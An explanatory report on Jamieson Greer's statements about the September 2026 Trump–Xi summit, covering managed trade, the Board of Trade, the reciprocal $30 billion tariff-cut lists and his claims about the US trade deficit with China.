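# US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer's account of the September 2026 Trump–Xi summit

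## The September 2026 summit and the US Trade Representative's part in it

Chinese President Xi Jinping paid a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September 2026 and met President Donald Trump at the White House on the 24th. It was their second summit of the year, after one in Beijing in May. The two governments agreed to a plan to lower tariffs on some of each other's goods, a short extension of their trade war truce, and an official dialogue on artificial intelligence. Much else remained unresolved, including Taiwan and the rivalry over technology, as ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted a few days later.

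Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, was one of the American negotiators. On the last day of the visit, he described on television what the American side had sought and what it had obtained. He said the two governments would manage trade in goods that raise no security concern, and that the most advanced American chips were not part of the talks. The White House had not yet published its summary, so for some hours Greer's remarks were among the few public American explanations of the trade outcome.

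### Tariffs, export controls and AI chips

A tariff is a tax on imported goods. The importing company pays it to its own government and then tries to recover the cost from its customers or its supplier. Tariffs are convenient to bargain with because governments can set the rate separately for each country and type of product, and each side can offer to lower some of its own. In 2025 the United States and China took turns raising tariffs on each other. The American rate reached 145 per cent at one point, according to the Associated Press report in BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. and China release reciprocal US$30B product lists for tariff cuts* (2026).

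Export controls forbid companies to send certain goods or technology abroad, or require them to get a licence first, usually on national security grounds. The United States controls exports of advanced chips. China controls exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, and dominates their processing.

AI chips are processors that perform many calculations at once. Developers train an AI model on thousands of them and need more to run it for users. Nvidia, an American company, designs the best-known ones, such as the H200. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai on the May summit calls advanced chips "a critical hardware foundation for AI development". Because of this importance, people in both countries look for any hint about chip licences whenever the two presidents meet.

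### From the truce to the state visit

On 30 October 2025, Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, and agreed to a one-year truce. Each government suspended some measures against the other, including a Chinese package of rare-earth controls that ChinaFile's *What to Watch at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) describes as held "in abeyance". The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) made a broader claim, that China had undertaken to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on these minerals. Chinese documents refer to the same arrangement as the outcomes of the Kuala Lumpur consultations, after the city where the negotiators had met shortly before the presidents did.

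In May 2026 Trump visited Beijing, where the two sides set up a Board of Trade, a joint government body to manage trade in non-sensitive goods, and a Board of Investment, a forum for specific investment problems. They also agreed to begin talks on AI. At the state dinner on 14 May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS expected the two to meet again at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November and the G20 summit in Miami in December. With those meetings ahead, neither president had to treat September as the last chance to settle anything.

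**June and July 2026.** Greer's office (USTR) says it asked American businesses and other interested parties how the new board should work, with answers due by 10 July. At the end of July, Greer and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held a video call of more than an hour with He Lifeng, the Chinese vice premier in charge of the economic talks. Axios' *Bessent sets stage for Xi visit in high-level China talk* (2026) describes the call as cordial, with some tensions.

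On 20 September 2026, Bessent and He opened the last round of talks before the summit (CNA, *Top US, Chinese economic officials meet ahead of Trump-Xi summit*, 2026), and Greer took part. Bessent said that he and Greer had a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" that Sunday (Mueller, *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*, 2026). The subjects included how to put the Board of Trade to work and how to set up a formal AI dialogue. The Chinese state agency Xinhua reported that the round took place in New York (Global Times, *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit*, 2026), and Greer's office had announced on 18 September that he was going there. During the week, Bessent said the two sides had extended the truce, which was due to expire in November, to 10 January 2027.

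Xi arrived in Washington on Wednesday, 23 September, for his first state visit to the United States since 2015. At the White House the next day, he spoke of a new trade arrangement and called it good news for industries and people in both countries, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026).

The visit ended on 25 September, after the presidents drank tea at the White House and toured the National Archives. In *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*, Holland and Brunnstrom (2026) described the summit as one of personal diplomacy without large public breakthroughs. Trump told reporters that "our farmers are going to be happy" but gave no details. Greer gave CNBC a few details the same day.

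### What Greer's office decides, and what it does not

Greer is a trade lawyer. In Trump's first term he was chief of staff to Robert Lighthizer, then the US Trade Representative. The Trade Representative has cabinet rank, negotiates trade agreements for the United States and administers some of its tariffs.

The office's strongest instrument is Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which lets the Trade Representative investigate a foreign government's practice and respond with tariffs if he finds that it is unreasonable and burdens American commerce. Greer uses this power often. On 25 November 2026, for example, he made such a finding against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR, 2026). That finding made the practices "actionable", the legal step before a penalty.

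The Commerce Department, not Greer's office, handles the tariffs that the president imposes on national-security grounds under a different law, Section 232. The law firm Skadden (2026) describes the same division for exclusions, the exemptions that importers could request for particular products: Greer's office ruled on requests under Section 301 and Commerce on those under Section 232.

Greer cannot grant or refuse export licences. A company that wants to sell a controlled AI chip to a Chinese buyer applies to the Commerce Department, whose Bureau of Industry and Security administers the controls. The licensing rules could change without Greer's signature. When he talks about chips, he is reporting what the negotiators did or did not discuss, and perhaps the administration's general line, rather than announcing a decision of his own.

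Bessent, rather than Greer, led the economic talks, with He Lifeng as his Chinese counterpart. According to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, four people with knowledge of the plans told Reuters in July that Bessent would also lead the American side of the AI discussion. Greer has a more central role in trade in ordinary goods. The Board of Trade's procedures name two American principals, Bessent and Greer, and one Chinese principal, He, according to a report by the Indian news agency IANS in Prokerala's *US-China tariff plan covers $30 billion each way* (2026).

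The months after the summit followed the same pattern. Greer and Bessent held a videoconference with He on 6 November, which USTR (2026) summarised in a public note. Later that month in Beijing, Greer's office and China's commerce ministry jointly chaired the first meeting of the board's working group on agriculture. Greer therefore witnessed the whole negotiation first-hand, but he speaks with most authority about the goods his office manages.

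### Greer's statements in late September

Greer and his office made the following public statements between 20 and 30 September. It was Bessent who spoke to the press during the New York talks.

| Date | Outlet or occasion | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | CNBC | Television interview, quoted in part by Reuters |
| 25 September | Al Jazeera | Remarks in the press |
| 27 September | Board of Trade recommendations | Written statement from his office |
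| 30 September | Global Forum on Steel Excess Capacity | Written statement from his office |
| 30 September | G20 trade ministers' meeting, Milwaukee | Opening remarks, released by his office |

The last two concern other matters. The record on the summit consists only of the remarks of 25 September and the written statement of 27 September.

The CNBC interview matters most but is the harder of the two to use. The quotations from it come from a Reuters dispatch carried by Al-Monitor, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Monday, says Greer* (2026). Reuters quoted four passages and paraphrased the rest. Two of the four, including the passage on chips, have words cut from the middle, and the dispatch gives none of the interviewer's questions. It therefore shows that Greer called the present state of affairs "a managed trade situation" that day, but not what he had been asked or whether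 he went on to qualify the remark. It also cannot establish that he left something out of the interview.

Greer's office often publishes a fuller record of his interviews than this. After the Beijing summit in May, USTR published a round-up of his interviews with ABC, CBS and Bloomberg, with extracts and links to the videos. In early September he appeared on a *Financial Times* podcast, and USTR's *Ambassador Greer Joins the FT News Briefing Podcast* (2026) links to the recording and a transcript. The dated list of releases from USTR (2026), which runs to 19 November, has no such entry for CNBC or Al Jazeera. That may mean very little, because Xi's visit ended on a Friday and by the following Wednesday Greer was hosting the G20's trade ministers in Milwaukee.

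Where Greer's written statement of 27 September differs from his CNBC interview two days earlier, the statement is the better guide to what the governments had settled, because his office chose every word of it. It is also more guarded. In the interview Greer said, "We've actually reached agreement with the Chinese on a number of these things". In the statement he wrote that the two countries "have recommended" goods that "could benefit from more favorable tariff treatment in the future", and somebody still has to act on a recommendation.

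### The order in which the documents appeared

Greer told CNBC that "we will release on Monday, I think, a lot more details", which pointed to 28 September. Both governments released more details before then.

The first document, the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), came the same night. It covers the whole visit and is time-stamped 03:29 UTC on 26 September, or 11:29 p.m. on the 25th in Washington. It announced the recommendations on non-sensitive goods, as well as results unrelated to tariffs, including a channel for the two governments to contact each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times put the channel in its headline, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026).

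On Saturday the 26th, China published its own list, which appeared in English as Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The fifth point covers the economic results: the Board of Trade, a reciprocal tariff reduction on $30 billion of goods, and the extension of the Kuala Lumpur outcomes. Beijing confirmed the American version of these points within a day, though it referred to an "arrangement" for a reduction and the White House had referred to recommendations.

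The product lists came last. Oduah (2026), in the AFP report *White House releases list of products US, China could tax less*, dates their release to Sunday 27 September, a day earlier than Greer had promised. The Associated Press, writing from Hong Kong, dates it to Monday the 28th. Time zones almost certainly explain the difference. IANS published its article on the lists at 8:20 on Monday morning in India, which was 10:50 on Sunday evening in Washington, and it dates Greer's statement to Sunday. The lists showed importers which goods the two governments had in mind, but not the new rates or when they would start.

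## Managed trade: what Greer said the United States wanted

In the "managed trade situation" that Greer described on CNBC, governments agree which goods will flow between their countries and roughly how much of them. An ordinary trade agreement sets the rules and leaves the quantities to buyers and sellers. Greer had explained the idea more plainly on Fox News in May, days before Trump flew to Beijing. Sim (2026) reported in *Trump trade chief says US wants balanced trade* that Greer wanted to discuss "bottom line outcomes" with China, meaning how much each country should ship to the other and what kinds of goods.

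For example, China committed to buy 12 million metric tons of soybeans from the United States, and in December 2025 Bessent expected it to finish by the end of February. The commitment specified the amount in advance, whereas a tariff cut might have led Chinese importers to buy that much or half as much.

Greer gave reporters a fuller explanation about a week after the CNBC interview, following the G20 trade ministers' meeting in Milwaukee. IANS's *US shifts to 'managed trade relationship' with China* (2026) quotes it at length.

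### The reasoning behind the policy

In Milwaukee, Greer said that China does not have a market economy and that its economic and political systems are so closely tied that change is very difficult. He would welcome market reforms but does not think the United States can wait for them. At a Harvard forum on 3 December, he called the two economies "a square and a circle", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Top U.S. Trade Official Says Harvard Should ‘Sit Down and Negotiate’* (2026). He told Axios in August that American officials had spent 25 years urging China to consume more and rely less on exports, and "everything got worse". He called further attempts to change China's economy "crazy", according to Brown's *U.S. trade chief calls trying to change China's economy "crazy"* (2026).

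Greer argues that if China will not change, the United States has to control its own side of the trade, though he does not want to end it. Under his approach, tariffs and other barriers stay on sensitive products and on those where he thinks China competes unfairly. The two governments try to keep trade in other goods steady even when they quarrel. On CNBC he gave American farm products and medical devices, and Chinese consumer goods, as examples of this second group. In a future dispute, he said, "we just leave those things to the side" (The Straits Times, *Details on US, China trade talks to come on Sept 28*, 2026). In Milwaukee, he estimated that the goods chosen so far make up about 30 per cent of American exports to China and 10 per cent of Chinese exports to the United States. Most of the trade therefore remains exposed to future disputes.

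Greer also prefers managed trade to confrontation. In April he called the relationship with China "stable", admitted that the word was boring, and said the administration was not looking for "massive confrontation" (Washington Examiner's *Trade chief says economic relationship with China is ‘stable’*).

The first step in this argument is the easiest to dispute. Michael Froman, who held Greer's job under Barack Obama, agrees that China's exports are a serious problem and thinks they could cause the next global economic crisis. But he wants the United States to build a coalition to press Beijing to rebalance its economy. The 25 years of failure that Greer cites mainly involved persuasion, so they are weaker evidence of what joint pressure from China's largest customers might achieve. Greer told Axios that he saw "nothing really different for us to be doing" with the Europeans, who could put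 up barriers of their own. He also said that continued engagement would have left the United States with zero growth, like Canada, Britain and Germany. Brown checked this and found that Canada grew by 1.7 per cent last year and Britain by 1.3 per cent, against 2.1 per cent in the United States.

### The same aims for a year

Greer had held these views since at least the autumn of 2025. The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, reported that before the Busan truce he called American tariffs of about 55 per cent on Chinese goods a good status quo. He also wanted more trade in "non-sensitive goods", such as American farm products and Chinese consumer goods.

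On 4 December 2025, Greer told a policy conference in Washington that trade with China should be more balanced, should "probably" be smaller "so we're not so dependent on each other", and should consist of non-sensitive goods. Reuters also quoted him as saying that "the decision right now is we want to have stability". Six days later he told an Atlantic Council audience that the two countries "should trade" but that the trade "needs to be managed" (Golden (2025), in *China’s overcapacity problem ‘doesn’t mean we can’t trade together’*).

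In 2026, Greer also described institutions for pursuing these aims. In April, according to Semafor's *Greer* (2026), he expected the Beijing summit to produce the Boards of Trade and Investment. He ruled out going to the Chinese to "pretend they're going to become a market economy". After the summit, he told CBS that the Board of Trade would be "focused on trade in non-sensitive goods", a statement USTR later republished. By early September, American and Chinese officials were choosing the goods, and Greer told the *Financial Times* that the purpose was to find a set "where we get balanced trade" (USTR).

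Greer had asked for roughly this arrangement a year earlier, so he was not inventing an aim on 25 September to fit whatever the summit had produced. He wanted less trade overall but also wanted to trade some goods "a little more freely". Both are possible if trade in other goods shrinks by more than trade in the chosen goods grows. None of these statements gives a target for total trade.

### The fall in the deficit with China

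Greer's favourite evidence that the policy works is the bilateral goods deficit, the value of goods Americans buy from China minus the value of goods they sell there. In Milwaukee he said it was $300 billion when Trump's second term began and was on track for $140 billion in 2026. He has claimed larger declines over time.

| When Greer spoke | His claim about the deficit with China | Closest official data |
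|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Down 25 per cent by the end of the year | $202.1 billion in 2025, down 32 per cent from 2024 |
| 13 March 2026 | Down 30 per cent | The same |
| 25 September 2026 | Down 40 per cent | January–July 2026: a pace of just under $170 billion a year, down about 43 per cent from 2024 |
| About 1 October 2026 | On track for $140 billion, down "more than 50 per cent" | The same |

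The March figure comes from *USTR Greer says he wants to ensure continued stability*, Newsquawk's summary of a CNBC interview. Yang (2026) dates the interview to the 13th in *US Trade Ambassador Says US Goal Is ‘Stability’ Ahead of China Trip*. The 40 per cent figure comes from Sputnik's *US Trade Deficit With China Declined by 40% Under Trump Presidency* (2026). Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but the number is consistent with Greer's other claims.

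The data for 2025 support his early claims, which were, if anything, too modest. *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, December and Annual 2025* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) shows that the deficit fell by $93.4 billion that year.

The $140 billion claim is harder to support than the 40 per cent Greer claimed on 25 September. It requires an average monthly deficit of $11.7 billion. The Census Bureau put April's deficit at $12.0 billion, which is close, but July's was $15.2 billion, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *U.S. International Trade in Goods and Services, July 2026* (2026). The second-quarter deficit was $41.6 billion, slightly more than the first quarter's (TrendForce's *United States* (2026)). The total for the first seven months was therefore no more than about $98 billion, a pace of just under $170 billion a year. This sum mixes monthly and quarterly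 series that differ slightly, but not by enough to close a gap of nearly $30 billion. Greer may have projected the year from figures without seasonal adjustment, which would give too low a total because American retailers import much of their Chinese merchandise in the autumn.

The US trade deficit with China shrank in 2025 as trade fell sharply, but by the ratio of imports to exports, trade became only slightly more balanced. American imports from China fell by $130.4 billion to $308.4 billion, and American exports to China fell by $36.9 billion to $106.3 billion. Americans bought $2.90 of Chinese goods for every dollar of goods they sold to China, down from $3.06 in 2024.

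### Goods that arrive through other countries

The deficit with China fell in 2025, but the deficit with Vietnam rose by $54.7 billion and the deficit with Taiwan by $73.0 billion. The combined deficit with all countries other than China rose by about $119 billion. This more than offset the fall with China, and the total American goods deficit grew by 2.1 per cent, to $1.24 trillion. In July 2026 the United States ran a larger deficit with Vietnam ($23.3 billion) than with China.

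Jason Furman, an economist who had advised Obama, questioned Greer at Harvard on 3 December. *Rethinking the International Economic Order with Ambassador Jamieson Greer, U.S. Trade Representative* (Furman, 2026) lists "trade diversion through third countries" among the points they discussed.

Diversion can mean several things. A Chinese company that makes headphones for American shops could send the finished headphones through Vietnam with a false label of origin, which is customs fraud. It could move final assembly to Vietnam and supply the parts from China, which can be legal. Or the shops could switch to a Vietnamese manufacturer that uses few Chinese parts. In all three cases, American trade statistics would record the headphones as imports from Vietnam at their full value. The bilateral deficit with China would therefore fall by the same amount, but American dependence on Chinese factories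 would fall substantially only in the third case.

Not all of the shift is diversion, however. American computer imports rose by $101.4 billion in 2025, and Taiwan is a major producer of the servers that fill AI data centres. Much of the increase with Taiwan probably reflects new demand for machines that China was not selling to Americans. Vietnam is the more likely route for goods that used to come directly from China. Imports from Vietnam rose by $57.3 billion, equal to 44 per cent of the drop in imports from China, though some of this would have come anyway.

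Greer knows about the problem, and in December 2025 he said that Mexico and Canada must not become hubs for Chinese, Vietnamese or Indonesian exports that bypass American restrictions, according to investingLive (2025). He also has a reasonable defence of the bilateral figure. If the aim is to depend less on China, it matters that Americans now buy some goods from Vietnam or Mexico, because Beijing cannot order a Vietnamese factory to stop exporting. Even a factory that only assembles Chinese parts gives American buyers an alternative source, and over time it may find other suppliers for those parts.

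That defence works if the concern is dependence, but the total value of trade is a crude measure of dependence. The United States spends little on rare earths compared with phones or furniture, yet losing them would hurt American manufacturers far more. The bilateral deficit could halve again and the country would be no less vulnerable to a Chinese ban on rare earth exports.

### Whether a deficit is harmful in itself

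Greer wants to reduce the overall deficit too. In April he told Semafor that he would judge success by real wages, manufacturing's share of the economy, and the direction of the total goods deficit. At Harvard, Furman asked him whether trade deficits are a problem in themselves.

Many economists say they are not, and begin with an accounting identity. Leaving aside income from abroad, a country's exports minus its imports equal its saving minus its investment:

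X − M = S − I

If Americans save $4 trillion in a year and invest $5 trillion, the extra $1 trillion of goods and services has to come from abroad, and Americans pay for it by borrowing from foreigners or selling them assets. A tariff on Chinese goods can change which country supplies the imports, but it reduces the total only if Americans also save more or invest less. Tariff revenue can raise saving a little by reducing government borrowing. Smitson (2026) makes this argument in *Surprising (Almost) No One, the US Trade Deficit Is Back*, written for the Cato Institute, a think tank that favours free trade, and it fits what happened in 2025.

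The borrowing is not always a bad sign, either. The economist Dean Baker notes that computer chips and other equipment for data centres drove most of the jump in the deficit in July 2026. He writes in *Trade Deficit Jumps in July* (Baker, 2026) that it is "not an especially big deal" that these chips come from abroad. A company that borrows to buy them gets a working asset in return. Furman is more enthusiastic, and Hoffman (2025) interviewed him in *Q&A* on why trade deficits are "a wonderful thing".

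In Furman's summary, Greer's reply at Harvard rested on structural surpluses abroad, the China shock and national security. The first is his best answer to the accounting identity, which has to balance but does not show which side moved first. If Chinese policy holds down household spending, China will save more than it can invest at home. In that case, the open American market takes in the surplus goods and money, and the American deficit is partly a result of decisions in Beijing. Setser (2026) gives this some support in *Is China's Surplus Really Shrinking?*, calculating that China's goods surplus would have grown by more than $80 billion in the first half of 2026 without a surge in gold imports. But he attributes the widening American deficit to investment in AI and a large budget deficit, both American decisions. His figures also show that the American tariffs have not reduced China's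 overall surplus.

Greer's case also has some historical support. In a Harvard Business School debate published by American Compass, a pro-tariff think tank, Oren Cass argued that the older case for free trade assumed trade deficits would correct themselves. The American deficit has lasted for decades. The China shock, the loss of American factory jobs as Chinese imports surged in the 2000s, also hurt some towns more than most economists had expected. Greer told the Harvard audience that economic models miss losses like these, and that the country lost 70,000 factories during globalisation. He said manufacturing makes up 9.5 per cent of the American economy, compared with 15 per cent in the average industrialised country.

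These are serious reasons to worry about what a country makes and where, but they are weaker evidence that the trade deficit itself is harmful. A country can balance its trade by exporting oil and software while its factories close, or run a deficit because it is importing machinery for new factories.

Greer also wants a smaller overall deficit, but it has not fallen reliably. For the first seven months of 2026 the total deficit in goods and services was 29.6 per cent below the same period of 2025. After nine months it was only 12.2 per cent below, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Trade Deficit Narrows in September as Imports Set Records* (2026). Even that comparison overstates the policy's effect, because importers had rushed to stock up before the tariffs in early 2025. Greer himself cited that rush in December 2025 to explain the high global deficit. In October 2026 the goods deficit widened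 by another 10.7 per cent in one month, to $149.5 billion (Forbes Middle East's *US Goods Trade Deficit Widens 10.7% To $149.5B In October* (2026)).

Furman also pressed Greer on prices. Greer answered that a television that is $50 cheaper is no use to someone without a job, and that the administration wants "people to be producers". This is a fair point about a worker whose factory competes with Chinese imports, but it is less convincing for one whose factory buys imported parts. *The Lawyer's Theory of Trade* (Wolfers 2026) points out that a tariff raises that factory's costs but not those of its foreign competitors. It also cites New York Fed research that found American businesses and consumers bore most of the cost of the 2025 tariffs.

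## The agreed tariff cuts on $30 billion of goods each way

The summit's main economic result was a plan to ease trade in the ordinary goods Greer had mentioned on CNBC: American farm products and medical devices, and Chinese consumer goods. Within three days of the interview, both governments had published lists of such goods, worth about $30 billion a year each way. Greer had said that future disputes would not affect a number of these goods, but the officials who presented the lists spoke of lowering tariffs, not of protection from new ones.

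### How the two governments chose the goods

The governments settled on the total before they chose any goods. American officials gave the figure of $30 billion in May, when Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to set up the Board of Trade. Evenett (2026) pointed out in *The Missing Deliverable* that Bessent's wording could mean $30 billion for trade in both directions combined. Greer was clearer on 26 May, when he spoke of picking $30 billion of goods to sell to China and another $30 billion to buy from it. He said the tariffs on these goods might be "not quite as high as what we have otherwise" (The Star, *US to seek public comment on which Chinese goods qualify*, 2026).

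Bessent said the Chinese goods should be things the United States does not intend to make at home again, such as fireworks and very cheap consumer products. According to Evenett, he said Americans would keep importing these from China whatever the tariff.

On 2 June, Greer's office asked the public for suggestions. USTR's *Request for Comments on the Scope and Operation of a Mechanism* (2026) describes non-sensitive products as those that raise "few, if any, issues related to economic and national security" or the resilience of supply chains. This wording comes from a question to companies and is not a legal test, so an importer of garden chairs could argue that they qualify. Comments closed on 10 July, and companies had until 27 July to reply to each other.

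The office asked who would gain and lose from each tariff cut and how much of the American market China already supplied. It also asked about cases where a part faces a higher tariff than the finished product. For example, if the tariff on a Chinese motor is higher than the tariff on a complete Chinese fan, an American company that assembles fans is at a disadvantage, and a lower tariff on the motor would help it.

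The office asked which American exports China kept buying despite its tariffs. Negotiators could use the answers to keep goods that would sell anyway out of the $30 billion. For Chinese goods, Bessent instead wanted products that Americans would buy regardless of tariffs. Together, the two tests favour the United States because tariff cuts might raise sales of the American goods they pick but not of the Chinese goods.

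The notice refers to goods of "equal value" and a "fixed amount of trade" but does not mention $30 billion. The law firm Skadden nevertheless told importers to expect relief on about $30 billion of Chinese goods.

American companies in China liked the idea of a board. In a comment, the US-China Business Council, which has 270 member companies, supported a structured way to raise commercial problems and said the lack of a regular forum had made them hard to resolve for many years (USCBC, 2026). The Chinese government held its own consultation with companies, local governments and business associations, including groups that represent American-funded firms, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. maintain close communication on board of trade arrangements* (2026).

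At a gala in Washington on 17 June, China's ambassador to the United States, Xie Feng, called for a tenfold rise in tariff-free trade under the board, Seth (2026) reports in *China's US envoy calls for 10-fold rise in tariff-free trade*. If he was starting from $30 billion, he was asking for $300 billion, almost as much as Americans bought from China in all of 2025, but the final lists stayed at $30 billion.

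The two governments give different dates for the board's creation. Greer wrote in September that Trump and Xi had established it in May. China's commerce ministry listed the agreement to establish it among the results of the September talks, according to Xinhua's *Eighth round of China-U.S. economic and trade consultations yields positive consensus* (2026). Both dates make sense because the presidents announced the board in May, but officials were still discussing its structure and functions in late July.

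### The goods on the lists

The American list has 77 tariff entries. According to IANS, they include plastic tableware, bed and table linen, umbrellas, kitchen appliances, playing cards and Christmas ornaments. Some entries cover only part of a product category. The entry for toys, for example, excludes any with radio frequency, Wi-Fi, Ethernet or Bluetooth functions, such as a doll that connects to a phone. The negotiators evidently considered even a cheap wireless connection a possible security concern.

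China's list is far longer. Chan and Leung (2026), in *US and China release reciprocal $30 billion product lists for tariff cuts*, counted 1,619 American items on it, including farm commodities, personal care products, timber and medical equipment. Greer therefore described the goods accurately on CNBC. The lists exclude chips, electric vehicles and batteries.

Both lists have the same total value, so the average entry covers about $390 million of trade on the American list and less than $20 million on the Chinese one. The two governments may not divide products equally finely, so the numbers of entries are not directly comparable. Even so, the potential benefits appear to be spread over many small export trades in the United States and concentrated in a few large consumer industries in China.

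The White House fact sheet said China would buy at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028, according to Human Events' *Trump, Xi reach $30 BILLION tariff reduction deal after summit* (2026). The Chinese ministry gave no tonnage, saying only that the two sides had added coal to the tariff arrangement and that this should "facilitate" imports in those years. A lower tariff makes American coal cheaper for Chinese power companies and steelmakers but does not require them to buy any.

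The $30 billion measures past trade in the listed goods and is not a promise of future purchases. Greer's statement of 27 September contained no new purchase commitment under the plan, so China would not be violating the arrangement if its hospitals bought fewer American medical devices next year. Apart from the White House's figure for coal, the arrangement looks much more like an ordinary, though limited, tariff agreement than managed trade with agreed quantities.

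Deputies from both sides drew up the lists and expect to meet through the board at least every three months to monitor trade in these goods. They can propose changes to the lists, though the governments do not expect to adjust them more than once a year. The deputies may also discuss adding products.

Tariffs are only one of the barriers to trade in farm goods. An American meat plant without Chinese approval cannot export to China at any tariff rate. The board's working group on agriculture is supposed to address such barriers, and China also expects the group to discuss Chinese farm products' access to the American market.

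### Which tariffs would fall

American importers can owe several tariffs on the same Chinese product. The basic one is the most-favoured-nation (MFN) rate, which, despite its name, applies to goods from nearly every country.

The United States charges other duties on top. Most go back to trade disputes with China since 2018, and they have changed often:

- **Older Section 301 duties.** In November 2025 these stood at 25 per cent for goods on three lists and 7.5 per cent for those on a fourth, according to EY (2025).
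- **Emergency tariffs.** At that time most Chinese goods also faced two tariffs of 10 per cent, one of them connected with fentanyl. The Supreme Court struck both down in February 2026.
- **The temporary global tariff.** Trump then put a 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world, with exceptions. It expired on 24 July, as Elevate GA's *Trump Tariff Tracker* (2026) records.
- **Forced-labour duties.** In July, Greer's office imposed new Section 301 duties on China and 59 other economies, on the grounds that they did too little to keep out goods made with forced labour. Beijing condemned them, according to CP24's *China tells US of serious concern over latest trade restrictions* (2026). The office had proposed rates of 10 or 12.5 per cent in June, as GHY's *USTR Updates* explains.

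In the June notice, Greer's office offered to change only "certain non-MFN tariffs", meaning some of the duties charged on top of the ordinary rate. The office did not say which ones.

China's commerce ministry said in September that tariffs on around 90 per cent of the covered products would fall to MFN rates, which would remove all the extra duties on them. The remaining tenth would presumably get a smaller cut. The American government has not confirmed the cut to MFN rates. Its framework contains no rate, and Greer wrote only of "more favorable tariff treatment".

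The difference matters to an importer. Bed linen is on the American list, and a shop that imports cotton sheets from China for $100 might face an ordinary tariff of 7 per cent, an older Section 301 duty of 7.5 per cent and a forced-labour duty of 10 per cent. These rates are illustrative, because the published lists do not give before-and-after rates for each product. At these rates, the shop would now pay $24.50 in tariffs. It would pay $7 if the rate fell to the MFN level, but $17 if the United States removed only the older Section 301 duty, which would also count as more favourable treatment.

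### How much trade $30 billion is

The lists cover a small part of what Americans buy from China and a larger part of what they sell there.

| Year | American imports from China | $30 billion as a share of imports | American exports to China | $30 billion as a share of exports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $438.8 billion | 7 per cent | $143.2 billion | 21 per cent |
| 2025 | $308.4 billion | 10 per cent | $106.3 billion | 28 per cent |

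Greer estimated in Milwaukee that the goods make up 30 per cent of exports and 10 per cent of imports. Those percentages are close to what $30 billion would be as a share of exports and imports in 2025. But the framework values the goods at 2024 prices and volumes, before trade between the two countries fell sharply, so he seems to have compared their 2024 value with total trade in 2025. With 2024 figures for both, the shares are 21 and 7 per cent. Greer's percentages would be right for 2025 only if trade in the listed goods had hardly fallen that year.

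If every product on the American list carried the same 17.5 per cent in extra duties as the sheets, and all those duties were removed, importers would save roughly $5 billion a year at 2024 volumes. That would help companies that sell tableware and toys, but it is less than 2 per cent of the value of all American imports from China in 2025.

Cutting tariffs on equal amounts of goods does not by itself reduce the US trade deficit. If the cuts raised trade in the listed goods by a fifth in both directions, American exports and imports would each grow by $6 billion and the deficit would not change. It would fall only if the cuts raised American exports more than imports from China.

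Bessent's view of the Chinese goods gives some reason to expect this. If Americans buy the same number of fireworks at any tariff, a lower tariff makes fireworks cheaper but does not increase imports much. American timber and seafood, by contrast, compete in China with products from other countries, so a lower Chinese tariff could win them customers.

Gary Ng, an economist at the French bank Natixis, told Chan and Leung that the cuts could help to lower American inflation and allow Chinese companies to export more of their excess production. Shops can choose between umbrellas from China and umbrellas from Vietnam, so some orders that left China because of the tariffs could return when the tariffs fall. This would raise the bilateral deficit, which Greer uses as his main measure of success, even if Bessent is right about the total number of umbrellas that Americans buy.

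### Whether the cuts have taken effect

The tariff cuts had not taken effect by 26 November, two months after the summit. Under the framework, each government has to decide on the cuts and carry them out through its own legal procedures, with no deadline. The Chinese ministry said both sides would reduce tariffs at the same time, once both had completed their procedures.

On the American side, much of the work probably falls to Greer's office. It imposed the Section 301 duties, and the Trade Act requires it to consult the affected industries before changing them. The comments it collected in the summer did not replace this consultation, because the June notice left all such legal requirements in place.

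Chinese officials suggested in November that they were waiting for the United States to act. He Yadong, a commerce ministry spokesman, said he hoped the United States would "expedite its internal procedures" and bring the arrangement into effect soon, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. additional tariffs on China, other economies* (2026). He did not say whether China had completed its own, so his remark does not prove that Washington alone was responsible for the delay. USTR's list of press releases up to 19 November contains no announcement that the cuts had begun.

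Some companies have already missed most of this year's benefit because of the delay. Richard Chan of Golden Arts Gifts & Decor, which makes Christmas decorations in southern China, welcomed the deal in September, but most of the season's decorations were already on their way to customers by then.

### Whether the goods are safe from future disputes

Greer said on CNBC that the two countries would set these goods aside "if there are tariff measures in the future", according to Al-Monitor. That promise could be worth more to a company than a tariff cut. A toy importer, for example, signs contracts months before the goods arrive, and a new tariff in the meantime can wipe out the profit.

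The official accounts of the arrangement do not include this promise. The White House fact sheet announced a "consensus on recommendations for more favorable tariff treatment", and Greer's statement two days after the interview was similar. IANS's detailed report on the framework covers the choice of goods, the meetings of deputies and the rules for changing the lists, but mentions no ban on new tariffs. China's commerce ministry did not mention one either. Greer may have been describing an informal understanding between the negotiators or his own intentions, neither of which an importer could rely on in court.

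Two months later, his office nevertheless did what he had described and proposed new Section 301 tariffs on China and the 13 other economies, along with its excess-capacity findings of 25 November. Most Chinese goods would face a rate of up to 20 per cent, which takes account of the forced-labour duty already imposed on them, and a smaller group would face up to 10 per cent. Products on the Board of Trade's American import list would be exempt, according to Newsroom America's *USTR Proposes Section 301 Capacity Tariffs on 14 Economies* (2026).

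The exemption would keep the shop's total tariff on $100 of imported cotton sheets at $24.50 until the promised cuts lowered it. Without the exemption, the combined duty for forced labour and excess capacity could rise from 10 to 20 per cent, which would raise the total to $34.50.

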